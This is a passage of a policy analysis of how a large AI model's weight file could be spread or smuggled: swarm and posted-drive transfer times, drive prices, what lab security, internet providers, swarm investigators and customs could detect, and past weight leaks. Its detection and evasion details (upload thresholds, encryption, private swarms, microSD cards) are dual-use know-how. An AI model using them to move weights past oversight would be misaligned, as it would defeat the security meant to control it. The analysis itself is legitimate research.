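The first limit holds because the seed has to send every part of the file at least once, and the second because the slowest receiver has to download the whole file. The third holds because N people each need F, so the swarm must upload N × F in total, and it cannot do that faster than its members' combined upload speed allows.

Mundinger and colleagues showed that a swarm can reach the larger of the two upload limits if downloads are fast enough and the pieces are very small. *Minimizing weighted sum download time for one-to-many file transfer in peer-to-peer networks*, a later paper (2010) on a similar problem, adds the restriction on each receiver's download.

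If a seed uploads at 1 Gbit/s and 1,000 receivers each upload at 20 Mbit/s, the first limit, the time the seed needs to upload one full copy, is 3.5 hours. The third limit is 6.9 days, because the swarm has to upload 1,560 TB at a combined 21 Gbit/s. In the best plan, each receiver gets about 5% of the file from the seed and the rest from other receivers. Each receiver needs to download at only 21 Mbit/s, so the second limit, which depends on the slowest receiver's download speed, rarely matters in a swarm like this one.

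If the receivers have fibre and each upload at 500 Mbit/s, the total rises to 501 Gbit/s and the time falls to 6.9 hours. Download speed could then become a constraint. A receiver downloading at 100 Mbit/s would still need 35 hours, although this need not delay the others.

The next table gives the ideal times for swarms of different sizes, assuming that nobody's download speed limits the transfer. In the second column, a 1 Gbit/s source sends the whole file to each person in turn, and the receivers upload nothing.

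| Receivers | One after another | Swarm, 20 Mbit/s uploads | Swarm, 500 Mbit/s uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 hours | 29 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 100 | 14 days | 4.8 days | 6.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 144 days | 6.9 days | 6.9 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 395 years | 7.2 days | 6.9 hours |

A swarm of a million members takes hardly longer to distribute a large file than a swarm of a thousand, because each new member adds upload capacity as well as demand. The total time is roughly the time one member needs to upload one copy.

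A slow seed adds little time when the receivers' connections are equally slow. If the seed in the 20 Mbit/s swarm also had only 20 Mbit/s, the time for 1,000 receivers would rise from 6.9 to 7.2 days. The same seed would greatly delay a fast swarm, because it would need 7.2 days to send every piece once, even if the receivers could otherwise have finished in 6.9 hours. Once it has sent every piece, the seed can disconnect and the others can complete their copies, as long as at least one copy of every piece remains among them.

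These best cases assume that all the receivers start together, upload at full speed and stay until the end. Many users close the program as soon as they have what they want. If half of the 1,000 receivers uploaded nothing, the total upload speed would drop to 11 Gbit/s and the minimum time would rise to 13 days. Under a ban, more people might refuse to upload.

Swarms can still handle far more data than a single model contains. In December 2025 Anna's Archive, a site that distributes pirated books and papers, said it had copied about 300 TB of music from Spotify, about 190 times the size of K3, and planned to release it through torrents. A music collection is easier to share in one respect, since a person can download only a few albums, while a user of K3 needs all 96 files. But a volunteer with room for only some of K3's files can still store and upload those.

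How long a public swarm takes to distribute a large file depends mostly on its members' upload speeds. In a country where homes upload at 20 Mbit/s, K3 takes about a week to reach everyone who wants it, and the spread of fibre is cutting that to less than a day.

### Storage prices in late 2026

A person with a slow connection can avoid the upload by copying the file onto a drive. K3 fits on a 2 TB drive with more than 400 GB to spare.

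Such drives cost about twice as much as they did a year ago, because AI companies are buying so much storage for their data centres. Engadget's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (2026) reported in September that an average 4 TB hard drive had gone from around $120 to $240 in a year, and an 8 TB one from about $200 to $400. A 1 TB portable solid-state drive (SSD), which stores data on chips instead of spinning disks, had gone from $85 to $160. Tom's Hardware's *Memory cards and flash drives prices rocket 124%* compared Amazon's prices for several memory cards and USB sticks with those of 2025 and found a median rise of 123%.

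The table lists prices from several points in the second half of 2026 and the number of complete copies of K3 each item could hold.

| Item | Capacity | Price | Price per TB | Copies of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket hard drive | 2 TB | $136 | $68 | 1 |
| Desktop hard drive | 8 TB | $400 | $50 | 5 |
| Large internal hard drive | 14 TB | $840 | $60 | 8 |
| Internal SSD | 2 TB | $244 | $122 | 1 |
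| Internal SSD | 4 TB | $439 | $110 | 2 |
| SD card | 2 TB | $550 | $275 | 1 |
| microSD card | 2 TB | $570 | $285 | 1 |

The prices of the pocket drive and the 14 TB drive come from the price tracker ListofDisks, on its pages *Toshiba Canvio 2TB HDTP320XK3AA* (2026) and *Western Digital Purple 14TB WD140PURZ* (2026). The SSDs are the cheapest current models that Tom's Hardware found for *State of play* (2026). Better-known brands cost more, and Samsung's fastest 2 TB model is $400.

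Data centres buy larger drives. In August a 30 TB hard drive, which can hold 19 copies of K3, cost $1,216, up from $495 a year earlier, while an SSD of the same capacity cost $22,600, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. Both prices come from VDURA, which sells systems that combine the two types and so benefits when SSDs look expensive. Seagate and Western Digital have told investors that their data-centre hard drives are sold out through 2027. It might therefore be hard to buy hundreds of large drives, but a person can still buy one or two at an ordinary shop.

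Drive prices may stay high for some time. Fisher (2026), in *How Long Could HDDs And SSDs Remain Expensive?*, still described them as inflated in November. Sozinov, in *SSD prices explode by 303 % in a year*, expects that SSD buyers may have to wait for new factories in 2027 before prices ease. The increase is perhaps $70 per pocket drive, which would add up for a group giving away thousands of copies but would hardly deter someone who wants a single one.

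The smallest object in the table is the microSD card, about the size of a fingernail. It already holds all of K3, so larger cards would mainly let people carry several models or a bigger one. Sandisk showed a 4 TB SD card in 2024, but shoppers still could not buy it about two years later, according to TechRadar's *SDUC cards in multi-terabyte capacities are already shipping*. Tom's Hardware's *8TB SD cards are set to ship shortly after a two-year delay* estimated that the coming 4 TB microSD and 8 TB SD cards could cost nearly $1,200 and $2,200. These cards use a newer standard for capacities above 2 TB, and TechSpot's *Sandisk massive 8TB SD cards finally close launch* reported that no card reader then on the market supported it.

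Other formats already hold more. Sandisk makes a 4 TB CFexpress card for professional cameras that is smaller than a matchbox and would hold two copies of K3. An 8 TB pocket SSD that Samsung launched in 2023 would hold five.

### Posting or carrying a drive

The effective speed of a posted drive is the amount of data on it divided by the time from the start of writing until the recipient can use the data. Writing alone can take hours. Copying K3 takes 2.2 hours at 200 megabytes a second, the speed in the smuggling example, and 4.3 hours at 100 megabytes a second. The 4 TB SD card that Sandisk is preparing has a guaranteed minimum speed of only 30 megabytes a second, at which K3 would take more than 14 hours. A portable SSD that sustained 1,000 megabytes a second would finish in 26 minutes, if the drive or computer it was copying from could keep up.

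Suppose a sender writes K3 to a 2 TB drive at 200 megabytes a second, the parcel takes 24 hours to arrive, and the recipient copies the files to a computer at the same speed. The whole process takes a little over 28 hours, for an effective speed of 122 Mbit/s. That is nearly twice the median US upload speed and six times the 20 Mbit/s of a slower home connection. A full 2 TB drive would reach 150 Mbit/s, because the delivery time is the same however much data the drive holds.

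A parcel abroad might take five days. The effective speed would be about 28 Mbit/s, slower than a typical US upload but faster than many uploads in the rest of the world. Over short distances, a drive is faster than almost any home connection. If writing the drive takes 2.2 hours, carrying it across a city takes one hour, and the recipient uses the files straight from the drive, the effective speed for K3 is about 1.1 Gbit/s.

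With larger drives, copying takes longer than the journey. Filling a 14 TB drive at 200 megabytes a second takes over 19 hours, and emptying it takes as long again. Including a day in the post, the effective speed is about 495 Mbit/s. Filling several smaller drives at once would be faster.

Drives can also spread a model to many people if each recipient makes a copy and posts it to somebody else. The number of copies then doubles each round, as in the unsplit case of Mundinger and colleagues' formula. If a round takes 2.2 hours of copying and 24 hours in the post, ten rounds take 11 days and supply more than 1,000 people. That is only slightly slower than an ideal swarm with 20 Mbit/s uploads, and it works for people with no usable internet connection. It costs far more, since 1,000 pocket drives at $136 each come to $136,000 before postage. Each sender also needs the address of another willing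 person, while members of a swarm need only the torrent.

Premise 2 is therefore weak for K3. The slowest common method, a 20 Mbit/s upload, takes about a week, and a sender who finds that too slow can buy a $136 drive. Both methods use ordinary equipment. The premise is stronger inside a guarded laboratory like the one in the smuggling example.

A much larger file would be harder to send over a home connection but still practical to move on a drive. The highest estimate in the reanalysis of GPT-5.5 implied a file of 16.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter. Sending that would take 77 days at 20 Mbit/s, or more than three weeks at the median US upload speed. The file would fit on one 30 TB hard drive, and writing it at 200 megabytes a second would take 23 hours.

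## Who could notice a large transfer

According to premise 3, somebody is likely to notice the transfer of a frontier model's file. The people best placed to notice are the security staff of the organisation that holds the weights, the sender's or receiver's internet provider, investigators who join a public swarm, and officials who search luggage and post. File size matters much more to some of them than to others.

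Kimi K3's 1.56 TB file is again the main example. A 30 GB file, which can hold 60 billion parameters at 4 bits each, shows what changes with a much smaller model.

### The organisation that holds the weights

The American research organisation RAND studied how AI companies could protect their weights from theft (RAND, 2024). It assumed from the start that frontier models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". K3 is in that size range.

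Size helps the owner because the machines that run a model rarely need to send terabytes to the outside world. They read the weights constantly but send out mostly text. A server that generated 10,000 tokens a second would send about 40 kilobytes a second, or 3.5 GB a day, and would take about 15 months to send as much data as one copy of K3. Even a 30 GB file equals more than eight days of the server's output.

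Few employees need to copy the whole file. RAND points out that most uses of the weights don't require unrestricted read access to all of them, so a company can have its staff work with a model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. RAND considers the model's architecture much harder to guard because an engineer can remember it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines with access to the weights, and in one month two of them send more than a terabyte outside for innocent reasons. If a thief uses a third machine, one of the three alarms is genuine. Security staff have time to investigate all three and can check which program opened the weight file and who was logged in. When the company moves the weights itself, for instance to a new data centre, staff can compare the alarm with a list of planned transfers. Some developers limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold their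 weights for this reason, as Anthropic explained in a risk report in February 2026.

This protection covers only the guarded copy. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. After a leak, such as that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, people share further copies over networks that no security team monitors.

### What an internet provider can see

Most internet traffic is encrypted, meaning the sender's software scrambles it so that only the recipient can read it. The provider can't see what a customer is sending, but it needs an address to deliver each packet, so it knows which addresses the customer exchanges data with, how much data passes and when. If the customer uses a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another company's servers, the provider sees that company's address instead of the final destination.

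Internet providers can sometimes trace a surge in traffic to a particular download. When the video game Grand Theft Auto VI came out in November 2026, the US cable company Comcast attributed about 24% of its peak traffic to the game, according to *Virgin Media O2, BT, EE, Comcast, Openreach and toob Report Record Broadband* (Baburajan K, 2026). The British providers BT and EE reported that game downloads rose most in the Scottish village of Fort Augustus. The providers could presumably identify this traffic because the game came from servers they recognised.

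A provider might recognise a large model in a similar way. If a customer downloaded 1.56 TB from Hugging Face, the provider could not read the files but could make a good guess at which model they contained, because very few models are that size, whereas a 30 GB download could be any of a great many. After a ban, though, Hugging Face would presumably remove the model, and people would get it from one another. The provider would then see a large encrypted transfer between two homes, which could equally be a family's video archive.

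No provider would notice such transfers in its total traffic. Openreach, which runs the UK's largest broadband network, delivers about 284 petabytes (PB), or 284,000 terabytes, to its users on an average Tuesday, according to *Openreach details UK broadband traffic impact from GTA 6 pre-loading* (Jackson, 2026). That is equivalent to about 182,000 copies of K3. If 1,000 homes downloaded K3 on the same day, they would add about half a per cent to that traffic. On 10 November, when players could start downloading Grand Theft Auto VI, Openreach's traffic rose by 94 PB, equivalent to about 60,000 copies of K3. A provider would have to look at individual customers to find people moving a model.

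### How a model compares with household traffic

OpenVault (2026), which analyses usage data for broadband companies, found that US cable customers used an average of 711 GB a month in the second quarter of 2026, counting both downloads and uploads. The median was 482 GB. Homes on New Zealand's main fibre network averaged a similar 741 GB in September, according to *Chorus data use climbs. Spark takes 5G lead in latest report* (Bennett, 2026).

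The table compares both models with these figures and with other common uses of a connection. The game's size and the range for 4K video come from Jackson. The backup is a hypothetical example of a customer copying a full laptop to a cloud service for the first time.

| Ordinary traffic | Amount | K3 (1.56 TB) in comparison | 30 GB model in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average household, one month | 711 GB | 2.2 times as much | 4% |
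| Median household, one month | 482 GB | 3.2 times as much | 6% |
| Average uploads on cable, one month | 58 GB | 27 times as much | 52% |
| Average uploads on fibre, one month | 94 GB | 17 times as much | 32% |
| Grand Theft Auto VI | 212 GB | 7.4 times as much | 14% |
| 4K video, one hour | 3 to 8 GB | 195 to 520 hours | 4 to 10 hours |
| First backup of a full 1 TB laptop | 1,000 GB | 1.6 times as much | 3% |

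K3 is large by these standards, but many households use that much data anyway. In the second quarter of 2026, 23.5% of US cable customers used more than 1 TB a month, 5.9% used more than 2 TB and 0.23% used more than 5 TB. POTs and PANs' *Broadband Usage in 4Q 2025* (2026) assumes that the US has about 120 million broadband subscribers. If cable customers are typical of them all, about 7 million households use more than 2 TB a month and about 280,000 use more than 5 TB. A household with median use that downloaded K3 once would reach 2.04 TB for the month, just over the 2 TB mark. To pass 5 TB, it would have to move K3 three times in a month, perhaps by downloading it once and sending it to two other people.

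Transferring the 30 GB model would not stand out from normal variation in data use. Average use was 767 GB in the last quarter of 2025, according to OpenVault's *OVBI* (2026). Over the following six months it fell by 56 GB, nearly twice the size of the model, at least partly because people use less data in spring. A single copy of Grand Theft Auto VI is seven times as large as the model, and every player has to download it because the game has no physical edition, according to Haddick's *GTA 6 Release Was So Big It Broke Internet Download Records* (2026).

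A provider has a better chance of spotting K3 in a customer's uploads than in their downloads, because households download about 11 times as much as they upload. Sending K3 once from a cable connection takes as much upload data as an average customer uses in more than two years. Few other customers can be uploading that much, because OpenVault's average is only 58 GB a month. Even if nobody else uploaded anything, the average would be higher than that if more than 3.7% of cable customers uploaded 1.56 TB in a month. The true share is probably far smaller.

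Fibre customers are harder to single out. They upload 62% more than cable customers, and OpenVault's *OVBI* for the first quarter of 2026 reported that 33.8% of them used at least 1 TB a month, compared with 25.0% on cable.

Households are also using more data every year. In 2019, 4.1% of US cable customers used more than 1 TB a month, about a sixth of today's share, and the group above 5 TB grew by 34% in the past year. Uploads reached 59.4 GB per subscriber in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 GB a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Global Q3 uploads reach over 59.4 GB per subscriber*. OpenVault attributes the growth to cloud syncing, always-connected devices and new AI tools. Unless model files grow as quickly, a copy of K3 will stand out less.

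### Why a volume threshold finds mostly innocent people

Suppose a government asked providers to report every household whose monthly traffic exceeds some threshold. In a country with 100 million households, 5% exceed it, which is close to the share of US cable customers above 2 TB. Suppose also that 1,000 households moved a banned model that month and that all of them are above the threshold. The share of reported households that moved the model is then:

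1,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

Of every 5,000 reported households, 4,999 are innocent. If an investigator spent one hour on each, finding one true case would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

The threshold narrows the search by a factor of 20. With it, the investigator would have to check 5,000 households to find one that moved the model, instead of 100,000. That is still far too many, because true cases are so rare.

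With a 30 GB model, the threshold would no longer help the investigator, who would do as well by picking households at random. Moving the model barely changes a household's total, so households that moved it exceed the threshold about as often as others do. About 50 of the 1,000 would be among the 5 million.

An upload threshold would work better against people sending K3. Suppose 0.1% of innocent households, or about 100,000, upload more than 1.5 TB a month, and all 1,000 households that moved the model sent out a complete copy. Only about 1% of the reported households would be true cases, though that is 50 times the share under the first threshold. An upload threshold would also miss people who only received the model.

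### Adding other evidence to volume

Investigators can narrow the search much further by combining volume with other evidence, such as timing. Suppose a model leaks, and 80% of the households that moved it started a large transfer within a week of the leak, compared with 10% of the innocent households above the threshold. If investigators look only at that week, they are left with 800 true cases among about 500,000 innocent ones. The share of true cases rises to 0.16%, which is eight times the share from volume alone but still very low.

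The timing of a jump in traffic could also mislead an observer. *‘GTA 6’ Could Break Traffic Records* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that some players could download Grand Theft Auto VI from 9 November 2026, ten days before its release. A sudden jump in a household's traffic during those ten days would have been very weak evidence of anything other than a game download.

An investigator can learn much more from the destination of the traffic. Suppose the investigator has a list of addresses from a swarm that is sharing the banned model. All 1,000 true cases are on the list, but so is one innocent household in 10,000, perhaps because the provider has since given a swarm member's old address to somebody else. That adds about 10,000 innocent households, so 9% of the households on the list are true cases. If the investigator also checks volume and keeps only households above the 5% threshold, about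 500 innocent ones remain and the share of true cases rises to 67%.

This calculation assumes that innocent households on the list are no more likely than others to be heavy users. People who share files probably use more data than average, so data volume would rule out fewer of these households than calculated. Even so, volume can be useful once other evidence has reduced the number of suspects, though it is almost useless for searching a whole country.

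Volume is most useful to an investigator who already has a short list of suspects. If K3 had been a closed model and one of the 50 employees with access to the weights had sent a copy from home, an investigator would have a 2% chance of picking the sender before looking at any records. About two or three of the 49 innocent employees would exceed the 5% threshold for total traffic, so anyone above it would have a 29% chance of being the sender. With the upload threshold, which only 0.1% of innocent households exceed, the chance would be 95%.

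Records of upload volume could also help to clear people. An employee whose home connection uploaded 40 GB that month can't have used it to send a full copy of K3, but could have used it to send a 30 GB model. A large file therefore helps an investigator, provided the internet company has kept the records and the sender used that connection. The records wouldn't show whether an employee had handed over a drive.

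### What anyone can see in a public swarm

Members of a swarm need one another's internet addresses to exchange pieces, so an investigator who joins can collect those addresses without a provider's help. Because the software also shows members which pieces the others have, the investigator can distinguish someone who has just started from someone who has the complete file. Encryption doesn't prevent this, since the investigator is an intended recipient of the data.

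For many years, copyright owners have joined the swarm for a film, recorded the IP addresses in it and asked a court to make the internet providers name the subscribers. Investigators enforcing a ban on a model could do the same. They would get few false positives, because nearly everyone in the swarm is there to get that model. The exceptions would be people such as journalists, researchers and other investigators.

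An IP address identifies a connection, which a family or a student house may share. If the address belongs to a VPN company, the investigator has to ask that company who was using it, and the company may not know. Mobile providers often give many customers the same address at once. A foreign provider may refuse to answer, so an investigator would need the sort of international cooperation that MacCarthy recommends.

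File size makes little difference to who could notice a transfer. Members of a swarm for a 30 GB model are just as visible while they are connected as members of a swarm for K3, but they are connected for less time. At 20 Mbit/s, a member needs about a week to receive K3 but only 3 hours and 20 minutes to receive the smaller model. An investigator who recorded addresses once a day would catch everyone downloading K3 at that speed, but only about 14% of those who left as soon as they had the 30 GB file. The difference largely disappears if the investigator uses a computer to stay in the swarm and record addresses continuously, which is easy to do.

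Outsiders can see the swarm because it is public. If a group of friends shares a model in its own swarm without publishing the torrent, outsiders don't know the swarm exists. Only the friends' internet providers could then notice the transfer, and they would see large amounts of encrypted data passing between a few homes.

### What a search of luggage or post can find

An X-ray can show that a bag or parcel contains a drive, but not what is stored on the drive. A 2 TB drive looks the same and weighs practically the same whether it holds K3, holiday videos or nothing. Travellers and online shops move huge numbers of these drives, so a customs officer who stopped every one would face the same base-rate problem as the internet provider and, unlike the provider, would not know how much data each drive held.

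To learn more, the officer has to connect the drive to a computer. If the files are not encrypted, investigators could compare them with a list of hashes, like the one in a torrent, for all 96 of K3's files. A computer reading 200 megabytes a second would hash one 17 GB file in about a minute and a half. A match would be practically conclusive, but this method would identify only exact copies. If the owner has encrypted the drive, the officer can't read it without the password.

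K3 is too large for a 1 TB drive, whereas a 30 GB model fits on almost any phone or memory stick. But K3 still fits on a microSD card, which an officer could easily miss in a suitcase. Searching every bag and envelope thoroughly enough to find such cards would be impractical. Physical searches, like checks of internet use, are therefore much more useful when investigators already have someone in mind.

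A much larger file, such as the 16.6 TB upper estimate in the reanalysis of GPT-5.5, might attract more attention. A customs officer might well ask a tourist why they were carrying a 30 TB hard drive, but would be less likely to ask about one in a parcel sent from one computer business to another.

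## What size did in known leaks and unofficial sharing

At least twice, outsiders have leaked model weights that a developer had trusted them with. A recipient of Meta's LLaMA posted it in March 2023, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leaker had to break into a server, and both models were well under a terabyte.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that several torrents soon offered the files, and that someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to LLaMA's official code page. The four versions, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters,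 would together take up about 236 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, gave The Verge a first-hand account three days later. Presser started with the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours at a speed of at most 33 megabits (about 4 megabytes) a second. Among the partly downloaded files, Presser found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had accidentally left it in the torrent. The link still worked and allowed downloads at 220 megabytes a second, so Presser was experimenting with the model within about half an hour.

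Presser then made the link public, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser needed another 90 minutes to copy everything to a Cloudflare storage service and point a download script at the new copy. Presser assumed thousands of people got the model this way.

At 220 megabytes a second, a file as large as Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would have taken almost two hours to download, about as long as Meta's link stayed open, so most people who tried would have ended up with an incomplete copy. The torrent would have stayed available, but at the speed Presser saw, the download would have taken more than four days. A large file therefore helps an owner who can close the source quickly, as long as nobody has already made a complete copy elsewhere.

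Size also affects hosting costs. Presser called this one of the biggest challenges in distributing large models, because storage companies usually charge per gigabyte downloaded. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, 1,000 downloads of LLaMA would cost $11,800 and 1,000 of K3 would cost $78,000. Cloudflare's service charged nothing for outgoing data, and the members of a swarm supply the capacity themselves.

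The link was on a public message board, so Meta could learn of the leak without monitoring traffic. It could probably identify the leaker too. Presser expected Meta to search its list of issued links for the one in the torrent. In a June letter published by the U.S. Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta about any takedown notices it had sent and any other efforts to track the model. They wrote that by then anyone in the world could get it. Guzman (2023) reports in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that Vice called the case the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

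### A Mistral customer's copy

The second leak involved a smaller file. In late January 2024, a model called miqu-1-70b appeared online, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, The Decoder reported. Some users suspected that Mistral had released it secretly. The company was known for publishing models without announcement, according to VentureBeat. The month before, Mistral had tweeted only a link to an 87 GB torrent of its Mixtral model and waited three days to describe it, according to Willison.

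Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January, in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced, that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The leaked version had been quantised, which made it smaller than the original. Its 70 billion parameters would take 140 GB at 16 bits each but 35 GB at 4 bits. A home connection with a 20 Mbit/s upload speed could send 35 GB in about four hours and 140 GB in under 16, so the leak would have been practical at either size.

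People noticed miqu because it performed well. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral in most early tests, and in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its own model and sometimes the customer who received it. Watermarks work equally well in small and large files.

Both companies had given the files to outsiders, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed this model "quite openly". This sharing probably explains the leaks better than file size does.

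### A lawful delivery to Los Alamos

Developers sometimes hand over the weights of a closed model on purpose. OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists from three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network by 28 August 2025.

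Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so somebody presumably carried the weights in on drives. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o3, but even a file of 16.6 TB, the highest figure in the reanalysis of GPT-5.5, would fit on one large hard drive. The case suggests that size is a minor obstacle when two parties cooperate. It doesn't show whether anyone would notice a secret delivery, because both sides announced this one.

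### Numbat, a supposed leak of 7.72 TB

A much larger upload was on Hugging Face by 1 November 2026. In *numbat*, an anonymous user, burner22, presented it as a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) of Anthropic's next large model. It supposedly had about 14 trillion parameters in 772 files totaling 7.72 TB, five times the size of K3.

These numbers are at least consistent. The page lists the format as NVFP4, a 4-bit format like K3's but with a scaling factor for every 16 parameters instead of every 32. This brings the average to 4.5 bits per parameter, so 7.72 TB holds 13.7 trillion parameters. Hugging Face's counter showed only 6.8 trillion, but this is not necessarily a sign of fraud. Each byte holds two 4-bit numbers, so a counter that treats each byte as one parameter would report about half the true number.

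Most of burner22's evidence was of this sort. The scaling factors matched the numbers they applied to, and the files matched their index. A forger could produce the same matches with a program that fills correctly formatted files with invented numbers. burner22 also pointed out that the name "numbat" appears in the source code for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. That source code had leaked in March 2026, so a forger could have read it too, and it included no weights.

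The upload's authenticity was disputed, but some news outlets treated it as real. On 3 November, 凤凰网 announced in the headline of *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026) that a 14-trillion-parameter Anthropic model had leaked.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. According to Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Numbat remains unconfirmed, and Amodei's statement counts indirectly against the upload, since it would be surprising if the theft of an unreleased model's checkpoint four weeks earlier had played no part in the decision.

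### Why large leaks are slow to check

The obvious way to test a supposed leak is to download it, run it and compare its answers with the real model's. The table lists download times for several models. The sizes of miqu and LLaMA are calculated, and Numbat's comes from burner22.

| Model | Size | Download at 100 Mbit/s | Download at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| miqu, at 4 bits | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 5 minutes |
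| LLaMA, all four versions | 236 GB | 5.2 hours | 31 minutes |
| DeepSeek-v4-Fable | 299 GB | 6.6 hours | 40 minutes |
| Numbat | 7.72 TB | 7.1 days | 17 hours |

No one can finish downloading a file before its upload is complete, and burner22 told readers that the files were still uploading. At the median US upload speed of 68 Mbit/s, uploading all of Numbat would take ten and a half days. By burner22's estimate, anyone who then wanted to run it would need about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 AI chips just to hold the weights.

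A researcher can start by checking whether the numbers in a single file have the patterns typical of trained weights. One of Numbat's 772 files is about 10 GB and downloads in 13 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. This check might expose a crude forgery, but it can't show whether the whole model works or who trained it.

DeepSeek-v4-Fable caused similar trouble at a much smaller size. Its name implies that its makers trained a DeepSeek model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. In *Chunjiang-Intelligence/DeepSeek-v4-Fable model is this legit?*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum asked whether anyone else had tested the model, because the user's computer could not run it. Some commenters elsewhere had called it a fake, and one thought it was a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. The user dismissed that idea partly because of the file's size, which was 299 GB. A model with 2 billion parameters takes up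 only 4 GB at 16 bits. Size can rule out a careless fake, but a forger could pad a small model with useless numbers or rename a large one.

Even people who can run a genuine leak may misjudge it. For several days after LLaMA appeared, Twitter users generally agreed that it wrote badly. Presser traced the problem to the default settings of Meta's software, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and got far better results by changing them. Poor answers from Numbat would prove even less, because burner22 described it as an unfinished model without the later training that teaches a model to respond helpfully.

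Copies of an open-weight model are easy to check, since recipients can compare hashes with the official download. The developer of a closed model publishes no hashes. It can compare a supposed leak with its own files, but it may prefer not to comment. Everyone else has to run the model, which gets slower and more expensive as files grow. This makes a very large stolen model somewhat harder to pass on to strangers, who can't easily tell whether it is genuine.

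### Torrent sites for models

By 2026 several websites were using torrents to share model weights that developers had already published. The sites' stated purpose was to keep the models available if Hugging Face or the developer removed them.

Pirate Face turns models on Hugging Face into torrents and supplies the official hashes. It covers models under two permissive licences, and by its own count more than 669,000 were eligible. Its home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, shows nine trending models, and the table lists the eight that have a size and a seed count.

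| Model | Size | Seeds | Downloads shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 91 MB | 7 | 252 million |
| laya | 843 MB | 9 | 0 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 6.7 GB | 7 | 2.2 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B, quantised | 12 GB | 3 | 1.2 million |
| Ternary-Bonsai-2-27B | 54 GB | 1 | 1.9 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 GB | 7 | 7.3 million |
| Xing4.0-29B-A4B | 62 GB | 1 | 13,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 1 | 497,000 |

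The three smallest models have seven to nine seeds each, while the largest has one. That fits the idea that volunteers avoid giving up hundreds of gigabytes of disk space. But Qwen3.8-27B has seven seeds and the two models closest in size have one each, so popularity seems to matter as well. With only eight models and such low counts, a few volunteers could quickly change the pattern. The page also shows models with 1,240 and 1,800 seeds, but these seem to be illustrations of the design.

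Seeds are scarce on other sites too. llama.garden, which lists torrents of models, has a form for reporting torrents that nobody can download because they have no seeds.

LibreAGI is a private tracker, a members-only service that helps members of a swarm find one another. People join by application or invitation. In *LibreAGI*, 박정환 (2026) examined the tracker's public catalogue. Members earn credit for seeding, and earn more for larger models and longer periods. Seeding the only surviving copy of a model earns four times the basic rate. The torrents have a setting that stops compatible software from looking for other members outside the tracker, so an investigator would have to become a member to see who was sharing what. According to the site, it does not store members' internet addresses.

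Closing the website would not destroy the members' copies. Another tracker could use the catalogue to recreate each torrent and reconnect the members who hold copies.

On 30 November 2026 the catalogue had 33 items totalling about 936 GB, or 60% of the size of one copy of K3. The items ranged from 2.7 to 84.5 GB and averaged 28 GB. Thirty belonged to the Qwen family. In 23 items, somebody had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. These totalled 391 GB, an average of 17 GB each, while the other ten averaged about 55 GB.

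### Why the shared models are small

LibreAGI's operators were prepared for much larger files than anyone had contributed. The site's credit system rewards members for seeding larger models, and its instructions recommend a piece size for torrents above 500 GB. Its small catalogue therefore does not show that people cannot share large models. Storage is still a consideration, since a volunteer with a 2 TB drive could hold either one copy of K3 or about 70 items of average size.

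The licence rules don't fully explain the gap either. LibreAGI accepts models under the same two permissive licences as Pirate Face, plus Qwen's own. Pirate Face lists the 765 GB DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash under those shared terms, so LibreAGI members could presumably have added it too, but they had not.

Hardware is a better explanation. A powerful home computer can run a 28 GB model, but very few people own a machine that can hold K3, and people are more likely to keep and modify a model they can use. For example, anyone who removes a model's refusals has to process the model and then test the result.

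Demand is probably also weak because most people had no need of a torrent. 박정환 found that all 30 of the original repositories behind the catalogue were still on Hugging Face on 1 December, with no restrictions on access. LibreAGI concentrates on models that are likely to disappear, such as individual users' modified versions, which they can delete at any time. Copies of a famous model like K3 are less likely to disappear. The site was also new; the Internet Archive first saved a copy of it on 1 November 2026.

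Other archives include larger models than LibreAGI does, so its catalogue does not show the limit of what volunteers will store. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) mentions LLM Torrents, which shares Kimi and DeepSeek models, and DrForbin, which shares GLM and MiniMax models.

If a ban forced Hugging Face to remove K3, people who wanted it would have much more reason to seed it, but also more reason to fear being identified. The present catalogues were built under neither pressure, so they are poor evidence of how a banned model would spread.

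### Cases missing from the public record

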